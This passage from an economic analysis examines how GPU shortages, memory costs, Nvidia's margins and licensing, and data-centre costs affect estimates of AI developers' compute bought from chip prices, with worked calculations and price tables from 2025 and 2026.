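In the first half of September 2026, for example, US online retailers sold almost all their own stock of the RTX 5090 in less than a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Third-party sellers on the same websites were asking $6,500 to $9,500. One of the cheapest offers, at $6,395, came from a seller whose recent reviewers complained that their orders never arrived. Nvidia later removed the RTX 5090 and then the RTX 5080 from its own US store, according to WinFuture's *Nach RTX 5090* (2026). In October, Nvidia denied that it had discontinued the RTX 5090 and blamed limits in its supply chain.

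A price series needs a rule for weeks when regular retailers have no stock of a card. If it keeps the last regular retail price, it shows no change. If it includes any listing, it jumps by over $1,000, partly because of sellers who may never deliver. If it leaves the card out, the average can fall because the most overpriced card is missing. TechSpot's rule of confirming stock avoids counting empty listings, but a researcher who follows it should also mark the weeks when no reliable seller had the card.

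Rationing matters in a different way for a large developer, which may have a good price but a limited allocation:

Chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and the seller's allocation

Suppose a developer budgets $1 billion for accelerators at $25,000 each, enough for 40,000, but the maker can deliver only 25,000 that year. The developer then spends only $625 million, and dividing its announced budget by the price overestimates its purchase by 60%. Dividing its actual spending by the price gives the right number, unless that spending includes deposits on chips that will arrive the following year.

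### Correcting a series for a shortage

The simplest correction is to drop the affected period, as Bergal did. In the ten-price example, this recovers the true trend exactly, but only because the other nine prices lie on it. Real series also contain periods of unusually low prices, and a researcher who removes only the periods of high prices biases the trend. In November 2025, the RTX 5070 sold for 13% less than its launch price. If the ninth price in the example were 13% below trend, a fit that stopped there would give 15.1 years instead of 16. Stopping just before a shortage can therefore introduce an error about as large as the one Bergal was checking for. Researchers should define shortages and gluts by outside evidence, such as memory prices or stock levels, to avoid choosing dates that give a convenient answer.

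Smoothing replaces each price with an average or median of the prices around it. The median of the five US prices for the RTX 5070 between November 2025 and August 2026 is $600. That is a reasonable figure for a long trend, but the card cost a third more than that in August. Smoothing works worst at the end of a series, because no later prices are available to show whether an increase will last. A running minimum, which is an extreme form of smoothing, would have stayed at $480 throughout the shortage, even though buyers could no longer get the card at that price.

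A researcher can also model the shock by adding a term for it to the regression:

log(price per operation) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × shortage

If the shortage term is 1 in one year and 0 in all others, the result is the same as dropping that year. Using a measured cause instead, such as the price of memory, preserves more of the information. TechSpot had estimated that a tripling of memory prices would add at least $250 to the price of Nvidia's 16 GB cards and about $200 to that of its 12 GB cards. The table shows how well memory prices explain the US card prices in TechSpot's August survey.

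| Card | Memory | Price above launch price | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $151 | $19 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 8 GB | $121 | $15 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $251 | $21 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 GB | $301 | $19 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $551 | $34 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $2,901 | $91 |

The prices of five of the seven cards rose by $15 to $21 per gigabyte of memory, so memory costs could explain most of their increase. Subtracting $19 per gigabyte brings the RTX 5070 Ti almost exactly to its launch price, but leaves the RTX 5080 about 25% above its launch price and the RTX 5090 at more than double. TechSpot attributes the RTX 5090's price largely to its usefulness for AI, so the remainder is probably a scarcity premium.

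This calculation is partly circular because it derives the $19 from the same prices it then corrects and assumes launch prices are normal. A better version would use what card makers pay for memory. Other costs may have risen too. Khullar (2026), in *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump*, attributes price increases in South Korea to more expensive silicon wafers as well as to memory modules costing $20 each.

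### Choosing a deflator

A deflator is a price index that researchers use to remove inflation from a series of prices. A shortage of graphics cards hardly affects a general index, such as the consumer price index that Bergal used, because the cards are a tiny part of what households buy. Card prices adjusted with such an index therefore still include the effect of the shortage.

Adjusting hardware prices with a price index for the computer industry can remove part of the increase caused by a shortage. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported in *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026, after falling at a rate of 2.4% in the previous quarter. If computer prices rose 13.9% over a full year while general prices rose 3% and a graphics card's price rose 50%, the card's adjusted price would rise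 46% using the general index but only 32% using the computer index.

Adjusting hardware prices with an industry index also removes technical progress. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so the index tends to fall over the long run as hardware improves. If the price of an operation falls 25% a year and the industry index falls 10% a year, the adjusted price falls only 17% a year. Over ten years, price-performance would appear to grow about 6-fold instead of 18-fold. The adjusted figure measures how much faster chips improved than computers in general, but a compute estimate should use the chips' full improvement.

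A general deflator is therefore the better choice for a long trend. For one year's purchases, the simplest method is to divide that year's spending by that year's price, without a deflator. If general prices have risen 25% since 2019, dividing unadjusted current spending by a price in 2019 dollars overstates the compute by 25%.

### Is a shortage noise?

Someone measuring technical progress has strong reason to treat a shortage as noise. Demand from cryptocurrency miners did not change how many operations a chip could perform or how much it cost to make. Prices also came back down after the earlier shortages, so a forecast that extended the high prices would have been wrong.

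This argument is weaker for 2026. Memory is part of the hardware, so if it stays expensive, the cost of producing a usable chip has gone up. The demand behind the shortage also comes from AI developers themselves, and it could last as long as they keep expanding. The three shortage episodes cover around half of the years from 2017 to 2026, so a forecast based only on calm years assumes better conditions than buyers have usually had.

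An estimate of what a developer can buy this year should include any price increase the developer pays because of a shortage. If the developer pays 50% more per chip, the same budget buys a third fewer chips. For large developers, the increase may differ from the rise in shop prices.

A forecast can combine both views by starting from the current price and letting the premium fade. Suppose the underlying price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, and a developer now pays 50% above trend. If the premium halves each year, it will be 12.5% in two years. Over that time, technical progress will increase the computing speed the same budget can buy by a factor of 1.74, and the shrinking premium will increase it by another factor of 1.33, for a combined factor of 2.3. Applying only the technical trend to today's high price would predict a factor of 1.74. Ignoring the shortage would overestimate the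 developer's current purchases by half, and those in two years by an eighth.

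## Whether consumer prices can stand in for accelerator prices

Anyone can track the retail prices of graphics cards daily, but large AI developers buy or rent accelerators, whose prices are rarely public. A researcher who uses retail prices to estimate a developer's compute is therefore assuming that the two markets are closely linked.

### The case for consumer data

Consumer prices are plentiful and go back many years. Asya Bergal's study for AI Impacts had more than 38,000 street prices over nine years, while Epoch AI's accelerator series has only 24 chips, nearly all with a single price. One wrong price matters much more in a dataset that small, and the series cannot show a price rising and falling within a year.

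Shared technology is another reason to expect the two markets to move together. Nvidia designs both kinds of chip and reuses its inventions across them. Tensor cores, for example, first appeared in its data-centre GPUs, and the RTX 5090 now has 680 of them. TSMC manufactures the RTX 5090 and Nvidia's recent accelerators on closely related processes, so an improvement in its factories should make arithmetic cheaper on both. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* notes that the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, even use the same chip, GB202.

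Nvidia's consumer and data-centre chips overlap only partly. According to *NVIDIA BLACKWELL RTX DEEP DIVE*, the consumer version of Blackwell differs from the data-centre version in several key areas. The two lines also began sharing factories fairly recently, because Samsung made the consumer cards that Nvidia launched in 2020.

### What the inference assumes

An argument from retail prices to developers' compute can rest on four premises:

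1. Price-performance improves at the same rate in both markets.
2. The ratio between the two markets' prices per operation is steady.
3. Large buyers' prices move with retail prices.
4. Large developers could use either product.

How closely consumer prices must track accelerator prices depends on the estimate. Estimating a long-run trend only requires consumer chips and accelerators to improve at the same rate, even if one kind of chip is always cheaper. Estimating the level of accelerator prices requires a steady ratio between the two prices and at least one date on which the researcher knows both. Tracking a boom or shortage requires the two prices to move together from month to month.

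If AI developers could freely use either consumer chips or accelerators, there would be reason to expect the two to have similar prices per operation. Developers would buy whichever chip offered cheaper operations, and its price would rise until the advantage disappeared.

### Rates of improvement

The usual evidence that price-performance improves at the same rate for consumer GPUs and accelerators is Epoch AI's analysis of GPUs released up to 2021. The doubling times for all GPUs (2.46 years) and for those used in AI research (2.07 years) did not differ significantly. This evidence is weak because the AI group is small and is also part of the full set, and neither group separates consumer cards from accelerators.

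Comparing individual chips gives a more direct test for recent years. The table uses launch prices for the consumer cards and dense 16-bit tensor-core speeds for all the chips. The card speeds come from Nvidia's description of its consumer Blackwell chips. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* lists the 2025 prices, $1,999 for the RTX 5090 and $999 for the RTX 5080. The RTX 3080 and RTX 3090 launched at $699 and $1,499. For the GB200, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that it offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar.

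| Chips compared | Earlier chip (billion FLOP/s per $) | Later chip (billion FLOP/s per $) | Gain | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 (2020) and RTX 5080 (2025) | 85 | 113 | 1.3-fold | 7% |
| RTX 3090 (2020) and RTX 5090 (2025) | 47 | 105 | 2.2-fold | 20% |
| A100 (2020) and GB200 (2024) | 21 | 67 | 3.2-fold | 30% |

Accelerators improved faster than either pair of consumer cards, even though launch prices of data-centre GPUs have been doubling about every five years. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the A100's price. The table uses the listed price of $15,000, but Epoch AI's sales series implies that buyers paid about $12,000 in 2023. At that price, the accelerators' gain drops to 2.6-fold, or 24% a year, which is not far above the RTX 5090's 20%.

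The two consumer pairs also differ a lot from each other, partly because a model name does not stand for a fixed amount of hardware. The RTX 3080 has a chip of 628 square millimetres, and the RTX 5080 has one of 378. A consumer price series can therefore slow down because Nvidia puts smaller chips in its mid-priced cards, with no change in the underlying technology.

### The ratio between the two markets

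By the same figures, the price ratio has not been steady. At launch, the RTX 3080 offered 4.1 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the A100, but the RTX 5080 offers only 1.7 times as many as the GB200. For the more expensive cards, the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.6.

Such a ratio depends on sellers' profits as well as on technology. A maker's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after paying the cost of production, so

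FLOP/s per dollar of price = FLOP/s per dollar of production cost × (1 − gross margin)

Suppose factory improvements halve the cost of producing both kinds of chip, while the margin on accelerators rises from 60% to 75% and the margin on consumer cards stays the same. Consumers then get twice as many FLOP/s per dollar, but accelerator buyers get only 1.25 times as many, because 2 × 0.25/0.40 is 1.25.

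The consumer market now has little effect on Nvidia's overall margin. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the remaining $8.2 billion under "Edge Computing". That remainder includes consumer cards, which therefore bring in at most about 7% of Nvidia's revenue.

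The company's overall gross margin was 74.8%. Its data-centre margin must have been between 73% and 81%, assuming its margin on the $8.2 billion was somewhere from 0% to 100%. That range is fairly narrow for accelerators, but the overall margin doesn't narrow the possible range for GeForce cards at all. A researcher therefore cannot use it to check whether the two margins have moved together.

Nvidia also creates part of the price gap through product design. When a tensor core multiplies 16-bit numbers, it adds the results to a running total of either 16 or 32 bits. A 32-bit total reduces rounding errors, so it is safer for training. The RTX 5090 has a peak speed of 419 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit totals but only 209.5 trillion with 32-bit totals. For the RTX PRO 6000, which has the same GB202 chip, Nvidia lists 503.8 trillion for both.

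The professional card is 2.4 times as fast with 32-bit totals. It has 11% more active processing blocks and a 9% faster clock, which together explain a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of two comes from the consumer card's slower rate with 32-bit totals. The professional card also has 96 GB of memory, compared with 32 GB on the RTX 5090.

Economists call this market segmentation, in which a seller offers different versions of a product so that customers who are willing to pay more do so. Nvidia's specifications show the same halving of speed for the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090, while the equivalent professional cards run at full speed. The halving therefore affects the level of a consumer price series but has not changed the trend since 2020. If Nvidia removed the limit in a future generation, that would distort the trend, because consumer cards would appear to double in speed without any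 progress in accelerators.

### What large buyers pay

Accelerator prices changed little in the years for which there are good records. Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The price of the RTX 5090, a consumer card, rose during 2025, from $1,999 at its launch in January to $2,500 for the cheapest one in US shops in November. Prices in the two markets can therefore move in opposite directions even in a year without a severe shortage.

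Large buyers also negotiate, and a customer that orders billions of dollars of chips can ask for a lower price, earlier delivery or better support. More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion, comes from what it calls hyperscale customers, the companies that run the largest clouds. Epoch AI acknowledges that sale prices vary by customer, volume and timing, but the discounts are confidential.

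Epoch AI's prices are already based on reported sales and large orders, and they are close to the $25,000 average that follows from Jensen Huang's totals for Hopper chips. Subtracting another 20% for bulk buying would probably count much of the discount twice. It would make sense only for a customer known to pay less than other large buyers.

Discounts may also change in a shortage, and retail prices wouldn't show how. Suppose a cloud company pays 10% below the average price in a normal year. When chips are scarce, Nvidia has less reason to offer a discount and might withdraw it, which would raise that company's price by 11%. Or Nvidia might keep the discounts for its largest customers and charge smaller ones more.

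### Accelerators in the 2026 shortage

Retail prices rose sharply in 2026 as AI data centres bought up memory chips. Epoch AI's accelerator price data stops at the end of 2025, so the comparison for 2026 has to rely on indirect evidence.

Nvidia's gross margin suggests that its accelerator prices have not risen as much as consumer GPU prices. Tom's Hardware reported that the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States more than doubled in price in the year to September 2026. If accelerator prices had also doubled and production costs had stayed the same, the margin would have risen from 73.4% to about 87%. It rose only to 74.8%, which implies that prices increased about 6% more than costs. Accelerator prices could still have doubled if costs had nearly doubled too, but that seems unlikely.

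This test has weaknesses. Nvidia was selling a different mix of chips in 2026, including the first systems from its Vera Rubin generation. Server makers and resellers may also have charged a premium that would not appear in Nvidia's accounts. For the following quarter, Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72%, which would mean its prices had dropped about 12% relative to its costs. Shops selling the RTX 5090 were raising prices far beyond the cost of the memory.

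The same increase in memory costs raises the price of a consumer card by a larger percentage than the price of an accelerator. By August 2026, the prices of most GeForce cards had risen by about $19 per gigabyte of memory. For an RTX 5090 with 32 GB, that comes to $608, or 30% of the launch price. The same increase per gigabyte would add $1,520 to the price of an H100 with 80 GB, or 6% of its 2025 price. The H100 uses HBM, which is more expensive than the graphics memory in consumer cards and may have risen in price by more per gigabyte. But even an increase three times as large would add only 18% to the H100's price.

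Nvidia may also be better protected from sudden cost increases than a retailer. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If those agreements fix prices in advance, a rise in memory prices would affect accelerator prices after a delay, and perhaps only partly.

Rental prices suggest that accelerators became scarcer, but less so than graphics cards. The index of completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the month to mid-October 2026, while prices of the graphics cards TechSpot tracks had been rising about 10% a month. Rents also respond differently from purchase prices, because a customer who expects better chips next year may be willing to pay a high rent for a few months but not a high purchase price.

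Retail GPU prices did not even move together. At the start of September, Connor (2026) reported in *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average* that the RTX 5090, the consumer card most similar to an accelerator, was 136% above its launch price across ten countries, while the average card was 28% above its launch price.

### Why developers cannot simply switch

At launch prices, consumer cards looked like a bargain for AI. Large developers still bought accelerators, partly because of Nvidia's licence terms. A graphics card needs a driver, the software that lets a computer use it. In its February 2025 driver licence, Nvidia states that the software for GeForce, its consumer line, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". It also forbids customers to use the software for commercial hosting, which includes renting out cards as a cloud service. A developer can therefore buy any number of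 GeForce cards, but would break the licence by running Nvidia's driver on them in a data centre.

The ban appears to be commercial rather than technical. Nvidia's separate licence for GeForce software has the same restriction but makes an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Mining runs cards at full load day and night, so Nvidia evidently did not consider consumer cards unfit for such use. TechRadar's early report on the ban, *Here’s where Nvidia doesn’t want you to run its GeForce GPUs*, explained it as an attempt to stop customers from using GeForce cards for deep learning instead of Nvidia's more expensive data-centre GPUs, then called Tesla. Raising GeForce prices instead would have hurt sales to gamers.

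Neither licence defines a data centre, so a university group with a room full of workstations might be allowed to use GeForce cards. But a company with tens of thousands of chips in a purpose-built facility is clearly running a data centre. It also has good reason to avoid a dispute with Nvidia, because it depends on Nvidia for its next order of accelerators.

The hardware would be a problem even without the licence. The table compares the RTX 5090 with the SXM version of the H100, using Nvidia's specifications.

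| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s | 989.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 trillion bytes/s | 3.35 trillion bytes/s |
| Fastest listed connection | PCI Express Gen 5 | NVLink, 900 billion bytes/s |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W |

It takes 4.7 RTX 5090s to match the peak speed of one H100. Together they have more memory (151 GB) and more memory bandwidth (8.5 trillion bytes per second) than the H100, and at launch prices they cost $9,400, compared with $26,000 for one H100. But a large model has to be split into smaller pieces to fit on the 5090s, and the cards must constantly exchange results.

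The H100 has its biggest advantage in that exchange. Its NVLink connection carries 900 billion bytes per second. Its PCI Express Gen 5 connection carries 128 billion, and PCI Express Gen 5 is the only connection Nvidia lists for the RTX 5090. Suppose each training step takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic, after which every chip exchanges 9 billion bytes. The exchange takes 10 milliseconds over NVLink and 70 over PCI Express, so the H100s spend 91% of the time on arithmetic and the RTX 5090s 59%. In this example, the RTX 5090's 2.8-fold advantage in peak speed per dollar shrinks to 1.8-fold. Good software can do some of the exchange during the arithmetic, but splitting a model across more cards usually means moving more data.

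Power requirements narrow the gap further. The 4.7 consumer cards use up to 2,700 watts, almost four times as much as the H100. If a data centre costs $10 million per megawatt to build, the space and power supply cost about $27,000 for the cards and $7,000 for the H100. With the chips included, the totals are roughly $37,000 for the cards and $33,000 for the H100, so the H100 is slightly cheaper even though its price per operation is much higher. This result depends on the assumed building cost and leaves out servers and electricity.

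Small companies and individuals can often use either product, because they may need only one or two cards and have no data centre. Their demand probably explains part of the RTX 5090's price increase in 2026. A start-up that cannot get an H100, for example, may bid up the price of an RTX 5090. But the link between AI and retail prices is loose, because a large developer will not cancel its order for accelerators just because the RTX 5090 is cheap.

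### Chips that Google and Amazon buy at cost

Consumer card prices are an even worse guide to what Google and Amazon pay for the accelerators they design themselves. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times as much performance as one spent on an H100, and a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 buys 4.4 times as much.

Those ratios compare two kinds of price. The H100's $26,000 is what Nvidia's customers pay, including Nvidia's profit. For the TPU and Trainium chips, Epoch AI uses its estimate of what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners.

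As a rough estimate, if Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of 73.4% in late 2025 also applied to the H100, a chip that sells for $26,000 cost about $6,900 to produce. Priced at cost, the H100 would offer 3.8 times as much performance per dollar. The TPU v6e's advantage over the H100 would shrink from 5.9-fold to about 1.6-fold, and Trainium2's from 4.4-fold to 1.2-fold. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from Nvidia's markup rather than from better chips.

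The procurement cost is still the right price for estimating how much compute Google can buy for itself. With $1 billion, Google can get as much peak performance in TPU v6e chips as another company gets from $5.9 billion of H100s. An outside developer that rents TPUs also pays Google Cloud's margin, which Epoch AI's figures leave out, so that developer's compute should be estimated from rental prices.

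No single consumer price could represent both companies that buy H100s and Google, which buys TPU v6e chips. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offers 2.8 times the H100's FLOP/s per dollar, so using it as a stand-in would overestimate an H100 buyer's compute almost threefold. It would underestimate Google's by about half.

### Comparing an RTX 5090 with an H100

The 2.8-fold figure depends on choosing matching specifications. Nvidia's product page gives the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk. A data sheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that the starred figures assume sparsity and that speeds without it are half as high. The dense speed is therefore 989.5 trillion FLOP/s. For the RTX 5090, the matching figure is 209.5 trillion, which is the dense speed with 32-bit totals. The calculation is then:

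RTX 5090: 209.5 trillion FLOP/s ÷ $1,999 = 105 billion FLOP/s per dollar

H100: 989.5 trillion FLOP/s ÷ $26,000 = 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar

Other pairs of published speeds give very different answers at the same prices:

| Speeds compared | RTX 5090 (trillion FLOP/s) | H100 (trillion FLOP/s) | RTX 5090's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, both dense | 209.5 | 989.5 | 2.8-fold |
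| 16-bit, H100 with sparsity | 209.5 | 1,979 | 1.4-fold |
| 16-bit, RTX 5090 with sparsity | 419 | 989.5 | 5.5-fold |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 104.8 | 67 | 20-fold |

The last row compares the two chips fairly, but on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the kind that matters least for training large models. Nvidia has devoted the H100 mainly to tensor cores, so its ordinary 32-bit units are slower than those of a gaming card. This is a serious problem for using Bergal's single-precision series to estimate accelerator prices, because the series tracks the kind of arithmetic in which consumer cards look cheapest.

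The next table keeps the correct speeds and changes only the price of the RTX 5090.

| Date | Price of an RTX 5090 | FLOP/s per $ compared with an H100 at $26,000 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch) | $1,999 | 2.8 times |
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 2.2 times |
| September 2026 | $5,000 | 1.1 times |
| Mid-November 2026 | $6,599 | 0.8 times |

In September 2026 the two chips seemed to offer nearly the same value, but the match was a coincidence and doesn't show that retail prices had become a good guide to accelerator prices. The ratio was falling from 2.8 to 0.8, so it had to pass through 1, which it did when the card cost about $5,500. By early November, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* was reporting a card on Amazon at $7,679.80, which would put the ratio at 0.7.

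The near-match also compares a 2026 price for the RTX 5090 with a 2025 price for the H100. In November 2025, with both prices from that year, the ratio was 2.2.

The match disappears with another consumer card or a newer accelerator. In August 2026, an RTX 5070 at $800 offered 2.0 times the H100's FLOP/s per dollar, and an RTX 5080 at $1,550 offered 1.9 times. An RTX 5090 at $5,000 offers only 0.6 times the FLOP/s per dollar of a GB200 at its 2025 price.

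A real test of the method is whether it predicts changes in accelerator prices. Between November 2025 and September 2026, the price of an RTX 5090 doubled. If accelerator prices had also doubled, an H100 would have gone from $26,000 to $52,000, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's almost unchanged margin. The method would have failed this test in the same month that the two chips appeared to match.

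### Levels

Researchers should not use consumer prices to estimate the level of accelerator prices, even after adjusting for a known ratio between the two. Suppose a researcher found in 2020 that the RTX 3080 offered 4.1 times the A100's FLOP/s per dollar, and used this ratio to estimate accelerator prices from the RTX 5080 in 2025. The estimate would be 27 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while the GB200 provided 67 billion. The researcher would underestimate the compute a developer bought by about 60%.

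A rough transaction price is much safer than a consumer price. If a researcher knows only that large customers paid between $25,000 and $30,000 for an H100, the highest estimate of the number of chips is just 20% above the lowest.

### Long trends

Consumer price data are more useful for long trends, mainly because they cover years with few accelerator prices. Margins and design limits can change the ratio between consumer and accelerator prices, but they cannot keep moving it in one direction for decades. Both kinds of chip also depend on similar factory technology.

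Using consumer prices in place of accelerator prices can cause large errors over periods longer than a few years. If consumer cards improve 20% a year and accelerators 30%, as the RTX 5090 and GB200 comparisons suggest, the ten-year gains are 6-fold and 14-fold. A forecaster can reduce this error by using consumer growth rates only for the early years and switching to accelerator data once they are available. The forecaster should rescale the consumer series to match the accelerator series in a year they share. Otherwise the difference in price levels would look like a sudden change in technology.

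### Short-run changes

Retail prices are a poor measure of short-run changes in what large developers pay. An analyst who assumed that the H100's price had doubled along with the RTX 5090's would calculate that $1 billion buys 19,000 H100s instead of 38,000. A sharp rise in retail prices is still a useful sign that memory or factory capacity is scarce. The analyst can then look for the effect on accelerators in rental indexes, reported orders and Nvidia's quarterly margins.

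## From a corrected price to a developer's compute

Dividing a company's spending on chips by the corrected chip price gives the number of chips it bought. But published spending figures usually cover much more than chips, and some of the chips a company has paid for may not have a building to run in yet or may be serving its cloud customers. An estimate of a developer's compute has to allow for the other spending and for these chips.

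### What a budget pays for besides chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for buildings, electrical equipment, construction labour and land. A server rack with Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 1,833 watts per GPU, so a gigawatt supports about 546,000 GPUs. The table gives the cost per GPU.

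| Item | Cost per GPU | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 chip | $37,000 | 46% |
| Rest of the servers, and networking | $18,000 | 22% |
| Building, power supply and other costs | $25,700 | 32% |
| Total | $80,700 | 100% |

An analyst who divided the whole budget by the chip price would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of 2.2.

The share of a company's capital spending to attribute to chips depends on what the company includes in that spending. Oracle leases its data centres and has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, so chips would make up about two-thirds of the total. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses for its retail business, so the share is much lower.

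Most developers also buy or rent several kinds of chip, so it is safer to convert the spending on each kind separately and then add up the compute. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on chips, half on H100s at $26,000 and half on GB200s at $37,000. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the developer gets about 19,000 H100-equivalents from the first half and 34,000 from the second, or 53,000 in total. Dividing the $1 billion by the average of the two prices per H100-equivalent gives only 49,000.

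### From purchases to the stock in use

Dividing a year's hardware spending by the price per chip gives the number of chips bought that year. The stock in use also includes chips bought in earlier years, but not chips the company has retired or not yet installed.

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre and go into operation. Epoch AI assumes this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, but notes that detailed evidence is lacking. The cloud company CoreWeave used to report an installation time of about three months, which it had cut to weeks by late 2025. Delays can also affect the whole industry, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months.

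Such delays matter because the stock is growing so fast. If it grows by a factor of *g* a year and every chip takes *L* years to install, the share of delivered compute in operation is

Share in operation = *g*^(−*L*)

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a one-quarter delay between delivery and operation leaves 74% of delivered compute in operation, and a two-quarter delay leaves 55%. A company whose compute grew only 20% a year would have 96% in operation with a one-quarter delay.

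Retiring old chips matters less when compute grows fast. With 3.3-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old make up only about 3% of all the compute ever delivered, so scrapping them all would hardly change the total. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its sales estimates for this reason. The simplification would fail for a developer that bought the same amount of compute every year, because scrapping chips after three years instead of six would halve its stock.

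### Owned and rented compute

A developer that buys chips can use them for years, while one that rents pays again every year. At $80,700 per GPU, $10 billion pays for data centres with about 313,000 H100-equivalents. The same sum rents about 571,000 for one year at $2 an hour. Dividing OpenAI's cloud bill by a purchase price therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

Annual rental spending divided by the price of a year's rental gives the average stock during the year. For a fast-growing developer, the stock at the end of the year is much larger. If spending grows steadily, by a factor of *g* from one year to the next, the annual rate of spending at the boundary between the years is

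Spending rate = first year's spending × ln(*g*) × *g* / (*g* − 1)

Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The formula gives a rate of about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024, 60% above that year's total. Epoch AI's figure of $3.58 billion is slightly lower because Epoch AI assumes Anthropic's growth probably came late in 2025.

Two developers' cloud bills may also cover different things. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon and Google use to sell access to its models, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that counting or leaving out such compute could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

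### The hourly cost of owning a chip

To compare buying with renting, a researcher can turn the purchase price into an hourly cost:

Hourly cost = (finance cost + depreciation + running costs, per year) ÷ hours used per year

Depreciation is the value the equipment loses each year. The finance cost is the interest on the money tied up in the equipment, or the return investors expect on that money.

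Suppose the computing hardware for the GB200 above lasts five years and the building fifteen, neither has any resale value, and investors expect 10% a year. Since the value of the equipment falls steadily to zero, investors have half the original cost tied up on average. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on the work of the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, puts the electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site at about $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other overheads raise the site's power use to about 1.47 times that of the servers, which brings the annual electricity bill to $3,500 per GPU.

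| Annual cost | Calculation | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of hardware | $55,000 ÷ 5 | $11,000 |
| Depreciation of building and power supply | $25,700 ÷ 15 | $1,700 |
| Finance | 10% × $80,700 ÷ 2 | $4,000 |
| Electricity | 1.47 × $1.3 billion ÷ 546,000 | $3,500 |
| Total | | $20,200 |

If customers use the chip 80% of the time, or 7,008 hours a year, it costs $2.88 an hour, or $1.14 an hour per H100-equivalent. The calculation leaves out repairs and taxes. Rasgon considers staff costs negligible.

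The result is plausible. In August 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a long-term GB200 rental at $3.30 an hour, which would leave the cloud company a margin of 13%. Epoch AI estimates that Google, which designs its own chips, pays less than $1 an hour per H100-equivalent.

The hardware's lifespan affects the hourly cost more than the electricity price does. If the hardware lasts only three years, the cost rises to $3.93, while doubling the electricity price raises it only to $3.38. At $3.93, a cloud company charging $3.30 would lose money unless the chips still had some value after the three years.

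Old chips usually have some resale value. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected resale prices for two of Nvidia's older data-centre chips. By March 2026, a V100 from 2018 had fallen from $10,000 to $60, and an A100 from 2020 from $12,000 to $1,900. From fitted curves, they estimated that a five-year-old V100 was worth 18% of its launch price and a five-year-old A100 42%. Similar resale values would cut the GB200's hourly cost by 19 to 44 cents. The difference between the two chips shows how hard depreciation is to predict. The A100 may have kept its value partly because newer chips were scarce.

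### The cost of a single training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to individual training runs. One of its three approaches spreads the cost of chips, servers and networking over their working life, charges each training run for the part it uses, and adds the cost of energy. By this measure, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

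With the figures above, 100,000 GB200s and their data centre cost about $8 billion. If that cost is spread over the years they are in use, a 90-day training run on all of them accounts for about a quarter of one year's share, or $500 million. Counting the full $8 billion as the cost of the model would overstate it by a factor of 16.

The study's dollar amounts are out of date. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting training runs of close to a billion dollars in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of each company's total compute use have replaced totals built up from individual training runs. The new estimates include experiments and running finished models, which a final training run leaves out. They do not replace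 the 2.4-fold growth rate, because they don't measure the cost of individual runs.

### When the invoice is not the effective price

Large buyers often get something besides chips for their money. A chipmaker might give a customer warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. Suppose a developer buys 250,000 GPUs at $40,000 each, for a total of $10 billion, and receives warrants worth $1 billion. The effective price is $36,000 per GPU, 10% below the invoice price.

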